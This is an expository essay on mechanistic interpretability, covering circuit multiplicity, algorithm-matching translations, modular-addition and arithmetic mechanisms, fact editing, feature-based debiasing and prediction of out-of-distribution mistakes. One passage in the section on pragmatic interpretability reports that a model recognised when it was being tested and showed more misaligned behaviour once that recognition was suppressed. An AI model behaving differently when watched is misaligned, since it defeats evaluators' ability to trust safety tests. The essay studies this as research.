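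The first circuit's output depended on the sequence feature, and the second search showed how the model computes that feature. But keeping every such local dependence would make the graph unreadable. The second search also found a feature for numbered citations, which probably reflects the texts Mueller used more than how the model counts.

### Many circuits in one network

A circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in it without the rest of the network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly.

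They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, but a neuron can have several such interpretations. For example, if a neuron adds the two inputs, its activation is 0, 1 or 2, and it computes OR if we count any activation above 0 as "on" but AND if we count only 2. The next neurons' behavior rules out some interpretations, but in this network an average of 536 remained for each circuit.

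Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' internal variables when the neurons' values were swapped between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to a point.

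These figures are less alarming because running a circuit alone, like a high faithfulness score, shows only that the circuit is enough to reproduce the network's behavior. Several circuits can be enough at the same time. XOR also has only four inputs (Méloux and colleagues added a little noise to them), so an interpretation has few chances to fail. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed tests with interventions. If two algorithms with different internal steps both pass, passing can't be sufficient evidence that the network follows one rather than the other.

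Evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that slightly different inputs lead a search to different circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but that these circuits do the same thing and can replace one another. In that case, the differences between them resemble the exact momentum of Anna's ball, which Strevens would leave out of the explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its own alternative circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons and found that alternatives are common when a model is unsure of its answer and rarer when it is confident. It also found that zeroing activations and replacing them with activations from other inputs gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so some apparent alternatives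 may come from the method.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works. Physicists likewise use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The comparison is imperfect because two accounts of a network's internal steps can make different predictions about untried interventions.

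### Translations that do the work themselves

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network implements every algorithm for its task if translations can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof's main condition is that each layer's activations are different for every input, so that no information about the input is lost.

This condition matters because activations can act like serial numbers. If each prompt has its own activations, a complicated enough translation can use them to look up the prompt, work out what value the algorithm's variable should have, and then look up a set of activations that will make the network give the desired output. The translation then does the computing, and the network only has to keep the prompts distinct.

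Sutter and colleagues showed that such translations exist in practice. They trained translations of increasing complexity and measured how often swapping a variable's translated value produced the output that the algorithm predicted. On the puzzle about matching pairs, a complex translation succeeded more than 80% of the time in a network with random weights. For "Mary and John" sentences, they used an algorithm whose one internal variable records the order in which the two names appear and reappear. They matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Untrained models can't do the task, so the algorithm can't explain how they do it.

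Simple translations gave more sensible results. Those that only rotate the activation space came close to a perfect match in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their match improved during training roughly as the model itself did. This suggests allowing only simple translations, though Sutter and colleagues could not give a principled reason for choosing rotations. Researchers once had the same argument about probes, because a powerful probe can also learn the task itself.

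A simple translation doesn't guarantee a good match either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear translations can connect causally unrelated features so that together they behave like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, changing the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations were less prone to this, but they failed to find meaningful features in tasks that needed a more flexible translation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that an exact match between a network and an algorithm doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is.

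Geiger and colleagues respond that the theorem can be read as an encouraging result about control. If a researcher can build a translation for any algorithm, the researcher can, in principle, make the network respond to interventions as that algorithm would. This is hard to fault on a purely interventionist theory. But for explanation, Geiger and colleagues also want a translation to work on new inputs.

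Testing translations on new cases seems a better safeguard than requiring them to be linear. When Sutter and colleagues trained their complex translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it failed, as a memorized list of answers would. But a correct translation could also fail this test if the real variable covers only a narrow range of inputs.

### The clock and the pizza

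Separately trained networks can do the same task in different ways. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes thirty small recurrent networks that all learned to tell without error whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. In ten of the networks, the smallest set of units that carried the running answer had two units. In nineteen it had three, and in one it had four.

Modular addition provides a clearer case, because the rival algorithms are known. The network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied places its two numbers on a circle and adds their angles, as one might on a clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks also place the numbers on a circle but then find the midpoint between them, a method they named the pizza algorithm. All pairs whose sums have the same remainder have midpoints on the same line through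 the centre, like a cut across a pizza, so the network can get the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

For example, with p = 7 and the lowest frequency, the midpoint of 3 and 5 is (−0.56, −0.27), and the midpoint of 0 and 1 is (0.81, 0.39). These midpoints are on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides of it, and both sums leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

The clock algorithm gives the right answer the same score for every pair. But in the pizza algorithm, the score depends on how far the pair's midpoint is from the centre, because lines that meet at the centre are hard to tell apart near it. Here are four pairs whose sums leave a remainder of 1.

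| Pair | Clock's score for 1 | Pizza's score for 1 at k = 1 | Pizza's score for 1 at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

A probe would find the circle in either kind of network, and removing a frequency would damage both, so neither result shows which algorithm a network uses. But the pattern of damage should differ. Removing k = 2 from a pizza network should do much more damage for 2 and 6 than for 3 and 5, because k = 2 contributes most of the first pair's score. In a clock network, the damage should be equal for both pairs. Averaging the results of this ablation can therefore detect a dependence, while comparing them with the pattern expected from each algorithm can help explain it.

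Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design or starting weights could change which algorithm it learned. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those that always gave both numbers equal attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm. This makes sense because a midpoint requires only addition, whereas the clock also requires multiplication. Some networks ran several algorithms in parallel. These networks can't be classified as simply clock or pizza, and removing one algorithm may leave the output unchanged because the others are enough to produce it.

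### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

A network may also lack any single algorithm that a person would recognise. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied how several language models, including Llama 3, answer short sums. They traced much of the models' accuracy to individual neurons that follow simple rules. One neuron might respond when the result falls within a range and raise the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a number's last digit, or to its remainder when divided by a particular number. Nikankin and colleagues call these rules a bag of heuristics because they have no particular order and the model adds up their effects.

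Suppose a model answers 24 + 37 with three rules. One favours numbers from 55 to 65, another favours numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, and the third favours odd numbers. Only 61 satisfies all three. If a researcher removes the odd-number rule, 56 should tie with 61. Removing the remainder rule instead should make 55, 57, 59, 63 and 65 tie with 61.

For one sum, a few heuristics explain the answer well. They show what each neuron contributes and how the contributions combine, and they predict specific mistakes. It is less clear that a list of several hundred heuristics explains a model's ability to add. For Cummins, much of the explanatory interest of an analysis comes from how simple abilities are organised, and here the heuristics' contributions are only added up. The list may also fail Strevens's requirement of cohesion, since the model may get different sums right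 through quite different sets of rules.

The list of heuristics is still better than a table of questions and answers, because each heuristic covers many sums and can be tested separately. The list would also explain patchy performance, since a model that relies on many heuristics should fail on the sums that few of them cover, whereas a model with one general method should not have such gaps. If models do add this way, a short, elegant algorithm would be a worse explanation because it would be false. A long list may be about as good an explanation as is possible, though a researcher should be able to say how many sums each new heuristic accounts for.

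The list may not be a full explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and concluded that they represent numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the clock algorithm. The two accounts may be compatible, because many neurons that each respond to a range or a remainder could together carry out a rotation, much as many short straight lines can approximate a circle. If so, whether the model has an algorithm depends partly on whether we look at its neurons or at directions across all of them.

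### Does a network have natural parts?

Every explanation of this kind first divides the network into parts. Sparse autoencoders find features meant to be easier to interpret than neurons, but *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) showed that these features depend on the autoencoder. A second autoencoder, trained on the features of the first, often split them further. A feature for Einstein, for instance, split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

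Redescribing a feature as a mixture of others does little to weaken the claim that an output depends on it. If removing the Einstein feature changes the answer, it still does so when the feature is described as a mixture of three others. The claim about the feature's role is more open to doubt, because "the model retrieves Einstein" and "the model combines scientist, German and famous" describe different steps, and the ablation result is consistent with both. To choose between them, a researcher could change only the German part and see whether later layers respond to it separately.

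Hu and colleagues suggest looking for whatever stays the same when the method changes. They cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that individual features varied between independently trained autoencoders but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Parts of a network may therefore be more stable at a coarser level than the one researchers usually label.

Philosophers disagree about whether neural networks have suitable parts. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), argue that studying a system's outputs piece by piece doesn't show how the whole system works. They want researchers to uncover its functional organisation with the coordinated strategies that biologists use. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2026), describes such a strategy, in which researchers divide the system into functional components, locate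 them in the network, and recombine them to show how they produce the behaviour. Rabiza finds examples in work on image recognition and language models by OpenAI and Anthropic.

By contrast, Stein argues in *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?* that central examples of interpretability research don't provide mechanistic explanations. Mechanistic explanation works by decomposition, and several philosophers have argued that some systems are too complexly structured to decompose. Stein argues that neural networks are such systems.

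Self-repair gives Stein's position some support. If a head's contribution depends on whether other heads are intact, we can't describe its role completely without describing theirs. But biologists face the same problem, and they still consider kidneys parts even though a person can live with one. The modular addition network is evidence against Stein's position, since Nanda, Chan and colleagues could replace most of its neurons with simple formulas and barely affect its performance. A general verdict on neural networks therefore seems premature. The modular addition circuit looks like a mechanistic explanation by almost any standard, while the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku are at best partial explanations because they leave out how the model computes where to attend.

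### What training selected

We can't ask a designer what a component of a trained network is for, as we could with a designed machine, so its "function" can mean at least two things. Its causal-role function, the sense Cummins uses, is what it now contributes to some ability of the whole system. Its selected function is the effect that explains why it is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but hearts evolved because they pump. The noise can still have a causal role, such as helping a doctor diagnose a patient.

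Training isn't quite natural selection. It repeatedly adjusts a single network instead of choosing among many, and some features may survive only because nothing in training pushes against them. Still, it favours some effects over others, and the modular addition study shows how this can happen. Nanda, Chan and colleagues divided the training into three phases:

1. For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its training pairs. It got almost all other pairs wrong.
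2. Until about pass 9,400, the trigonometric circuit gradually formed. The network still did badly on new pairs, because the memorised answers interfered.
3. By about pass 14,000, the memorised answers had faded, and the network had become accurate on new pairs.

The researchers could track the second phase by removing the circuit's frequencies at different points in training. The network's accuracy on its training pairs came to depend on those frequencies well before its results on new pairs improved. During this phase, the memorised answers and the circuit both helped the network with the training pairs, so its answers had two partly redundant causes.

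To explain why the circuit replaced the memorised answers, Nanda, Chan and colleagues point to weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training. The circuit needs smaller weights than memorisation to give equally good answers, so weight decay favours it. Accuracy on the training pairs doesn't explain the change, since the network already got them right by memorising.

The circuit gets the training pairs right by adding, and the same operations work for every pair, so it seems too narrow to say that its selected function is only to get the training pairs right with small weights. On that strict reading, its success on the other 70% of pairs, which never influenced training, is a by-product, like the noise of a heart. Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether the function of a frog's visual system is to detect flies or small dark things, since frogs flick their tongues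 at any small dark moving thing. Selection alone may not settle the question. In the network, at least, we can describe what the circuit does now without settling what training selected it for.

Backup components separate the two kinds of function more sharply. McGrath and colleagues find the Hydra effect puzzling, because nobody ablates layers when a model is in ordinary use, so the parameters that provide the protection seem wasted. They suggest, while stressing that this is conjecture, that training might occasionally break components, so that a network able to cope with the damage would learn better. If this is right, the ability to take over has a selected function but no causal role in the undamaged model. LayerNorm, by contrast, compensates for ablated heads only by accident, since engineers included it to keep training stable.

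## What can be done with an explanation that a detected dependence does not allow?

Explaining how a network uses a feature takes much more work than showing that its output depends on the feature. The extra work could help people change what a model does or predict how it will handle unfamiliar inputs. Studies have tested both uses, and in some of them detection alone was nearly enough.

### Finding a fact and changing it

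Suppose someone wants a language model to complete "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Sweden" instead of "Spain". It seems sensible to find the layer where the model stores the fact and edit it there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

They located facts with causal tracing, a form of patching. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, here the university's name, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. Then they restored the original MLP activations in a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the resulting recovery, calculated as for any other patch but using the probability of the right answer.

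To edit the facts, they used ROME, which rewrites some of the weights in a single MLP layer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If editing the layer that stores a fact helps, edits should work better where the tracing effect is larger.

Across 652 facts, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

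The first of those percentages is less impressive than it looks. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. Much of the variance therefore probably comes from the last layer, and there were few failures elsewhere for tracing to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. There the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most in an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, in which the researchers left the noise in and edited the model to give the true answer despite it.

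This is possible because tracing shows which activations carry information about the fact while the model runs, whereas an editor wants to know where changing the weights would change the answer. Each layer adds to a running total, so one layer can outweigh another without altering it. Suppose the total favours "Spain" over "Sweden" by 4 points, most of which come from layer 17. If an edit makes layer 6 add 9 points for "Sweden", the answer changes even though layer 17 contributes the same amount as before. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to. They leave this as a hypothesis, partly because transformers usually break when their layers are reordered.

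The study shows that one detected dependence can be a poor guide to another. It also weakens a common way of checking claims about where a model stores something, which is to edit that place and see whether the behaviour changes, because the edit might have worked almost anywhere. Causal tracing only detects a dependence, without explaining how later layers turn the restored activations into "Spain", so the study doesn't show that explanations are useless for editing.

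Tracing was of some use to editors because it drew attention to the activations at the last word of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it targets that word. But people could edit these facts very reliably without knowing how the model recalls them.

### Removing a reliance on gender

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) dealt with a version of the husky problem. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using training data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. They then tried to remove the classifier's reliance on gender without using any labelled biographies of female professors or male nurses.

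They built the classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M and corrected it in four steps:

1. They used sparse autoencoders to divide the activations into features, estimated how much each one affected the classifier's performance, and kept the 67 with the largest effects.
2. They read each feature, by looking at the texts that activated it most and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 to be irrelevant to a person's profession. Some, for example, promoted words associated with women.
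3. They set those 55 features to zero.
4. They retrained the last stage of the classifier on the same biased biographies.

The table shows results on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The middle column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% would mean no reliance on gender.

| Version of the classifier | Right about profession | Matches gender | Right about profession in the worst group |
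|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without randomly chosen features | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| Without the 55 features chosen by reading | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, after retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Without 55 features chosen by their measured effects on balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

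In Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, the same procedure reduced the match with gender from 81.9% to 51.5%, but accuracy on profession reached only 76.0%. Retraining then raised that accuracy to 95.0%.

The first step, which only detects dependence, was not enough on its own. In the training data, a feature for being a woman and a feature for being a nurse both help the classifier get the right answer, so the researchers couldn't tell them apart by the size of their effects. They had to find out what each feature tracked, which is one part of an explanation. They didn't need to know how the features combined, and the procedure would have worked as well on a plain list of features as on a circuit.

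Reading the features also substituted for balanced data. In the fifth row of the table, the researchers chose features by measuring their effects on balanced biographies, without reading the features. Overall accuracy was the same as with reading, but accuracy for the worst group was lower. In Gemma, measuring gave slightly higher accuracy than reading, both overall and for the worst group. However, someone who has balanced biographies can also just train on them.

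A follow-up post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the task was too easy to show much. SHIFT is the procedure and Bias in Bios is the dataset. Removing only the ten features found immediately after the embeddings, where the model has barely begun to combine words, gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% overall and 58.5% in the worst group. The post also describes the much simpler method of deleting gendered pronouns and titles from the biographies before training. A classifier trained that way on an early layer reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group, without any sparse autoencoder.

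Most of what the researchers needed to know was that the classifier relied on words like "she", which many people would have guessed. But people have to suspect the problem before they can delete the right words, whereas someone reading through features might notice a reliance that nobody had thought of. The experiment couldn't test that advantage because the researchers had introduced the gender problem themselves.

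### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

The best evidence that knowing a component's role has practical value comes from prediction. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on inputs unlike those they had used to study it. Geiger and colleagues cite these experiments with Turkish lira in defence of simple translations.

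Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, needs an existing account of how the model does the task. For "Mary and John" sentences, the account has one internal variable, which records whether the answer is the first or the second name. To predict whether the model handles an unfamiliar sentence correctly, the researchers do the following:

1. They run the model on that sentence and record the activations that are supposed to carry the variable.
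2. They patch those activations into a familiar sentence with other names, which the model normally gets right.
3. They check whether the model now gives the name that the account predicts.
4. They repeat this with several familiar sentences and average the results.

If the patched activations reliably have the predicted effect, the method bets that the model's original answer was right.

The table compares this with three alternatives. One uses the model's confidence in its answer, for which the table gives the best of several versions. The other two train a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones, one using activations from the last word of the prompt and the other using activations from the place that carries the causal variable. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

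| Change to the inputs | Confidence | Probe on the last word | Probe on the causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price questions in another currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| "Mary and John" sentences with names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice questions with distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed conditions tested, but its advantage was much less clear on familiar inputs. On price questions with the usual dollar signs, the probe on the last word scored 0.96 and simulation scored 0.91. Someone who tested only those questions would have picked the probe, which did far worse once the currency changed.

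The probe and the simulation, shown in the last two columns of the table, both use activations that interventions had already shown to matter. The probe learns whatever pattern in those activations correlates with correct answers, while the simulation also uses a claim about what the variable means and what the model should output for each of its values. That claim made a large difference for prices and names. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the simulation also runs the model many more times.

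Huang and colleagues found that some components in early layers strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was right. They suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not it goes on to succeed. For example, a model might represent a price correctly and then compare it wrongly with the upper limit. Swapping the price would change the answer, but knowing that the model had represented it would not help much in predicting whether the answer was right.

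The method first requires an account of the task, and for multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to algebra, the known account covers little more than the format. On familiar questions of this kind, simulation scored 0.79 and confidence 0.81. The researchers also have to run the model on each new input to check whether the mechanism still works there. They can't predict from the account alone which kinds of input will break it.

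### One circuit, many scores

If explanations help with unfamiliar inputs, the circuits they describe should remain accurate when conditions change. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that small changes to the test can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. Joshi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that circuits are brittle when the inputs change, but Miller and colleagues mainly varied the method of ablation.

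Miller and colleagues list six choices a researcher has to make, including what to put in place of an activation, which word positions to ablate, and whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices.

The result of a faithfulness test can depend on whether researchers ablate components or connections. Suppose a circuit includes heads A and B but not the connection from A to B. If researchers ablate every component outside the circuit, that connection remains, so the circuit's performance can depend on a connection it supposedly doesn't need. If they ablate every connection outside the circuit, B no longer receives the right information from A. Wang and colleagues described their circuit for "Mary and John" as a set of connections but tested its faithfulness by ablating components.

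Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the circuit's task. For instance, the averages in the "Mary and John" tests already carry the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the right name.

This weakens circuits as a basis for predictions, though not in the way that failures on new inputs would. A score of 87% under one ablation depends on both the circuit and the test, so researchers can't tell from the score alone how the circuit will do in other tests. An account of each component's role lets them work out which ablations should do damage and why.

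### The case for settling for less

Neel Nanda, who led the work on the modular addition network, now runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that has stopped making complete reverse engineering its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that the team still sees value in ambitious work but considers a nearly complete account of a large model far out of reach. The team wants researchers to judge their progress by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems chosen because solving them would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal, such as making AI safe. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting the model, and inventing new ones only when those fail.

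Its main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the model. But the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. To do this, they did not have to explain how the model recognises a test. In a talk on the same subject, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) emphasised that simple steering had worked better here than more complex methods.

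The team also cites its own disappointing results. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mostly by measuring how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. It learned little from those measurements about whether the features were useful. It had also predicted that a probe built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary probe, but this turned out to be mostly false.

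This result is compatible with the success of counterfactual simulation. A feature that people can read isn't necessarily one that the model uses for the task, but Huang and colleagues chose their variables because interventions had shown that the model uses them.

More recent evidence also favours simple methods for some purposes. The 2026 survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues describes a benchmark for controlling which language a version of Llama 3.1 writes in. Steering with a direction found by subtracting average activations scored 84.5, while a similar method using sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the features may not explain the whole gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that a feature can be useful for control even if the account of its mechanism is wrong.

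The pragmatic case is strongest when researchers can test an intervention on the kinds of input the model will receive in use. If removing a feature fixes a classifier on a large, representative sample, they may have little practical reason to find out how the feature worked. The Claude example is less straightforward, because to read the 8% as the rate at which the model would misbehave outside tests, researchers have to assume that the direction affects the model's recognition of tests and not, for example, its general caution. This assumption is about what the direction contributes, so even this use of steering relies on part of an explanation.

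### When will the dependence persist?

Joshi and colleagues reply to the pragmatic position by asking when success on a proxy task should carry over to other conditions. They argue that researchers can use proxy tasks but need causal assumptions to say where a result will hold. If tone and topic always change together in the available texts, no amount of such data will separate a feature for tone from one for topic. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near them.

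In the small network y = ReLU(x₁ + h − 1), a detected dependence can disappear when the input changes. Suppose h either is always 1 or copies x₂, and a researcher has only seen inputs where x₂ is 1. On the input (1, 1), setting h to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0 in both cases. On (1, 0), the same ablation still changes the output from 1 to 0 if h is always 1, but does nothing if h copies x₂, because h is already 0. The researcher can predict which will happen if they know how the network computes h, but not by repeating the original experiment.

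Supporters of the pragmatic approach could answer that researchers should include inputs like (1, 0) in the proxy task. That is good advice when they can think of such inputs and obtain them. In the biographies experiment, the missing female professors were easy to think of. The situations that a widely used chatbot will face are harder to list in advance, and an explanation of how the chatbot works may help researchers decide which ones to test. Barez and colleagues list the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary among the field's open problems.

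Judging research by its performance on present tasks may also lead researchers to discard explanations too early. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that interpretability work must now beat simpler methods to continue, whether or not it has produced any understanding. Newton's explanation of the tides would have failed such a test, since it predicted them no better than sailors' tables did. This doesn't show that interpretability will produce a comparable explanation, and a team with a model to test next month may reasonably prefer the simpler methods.
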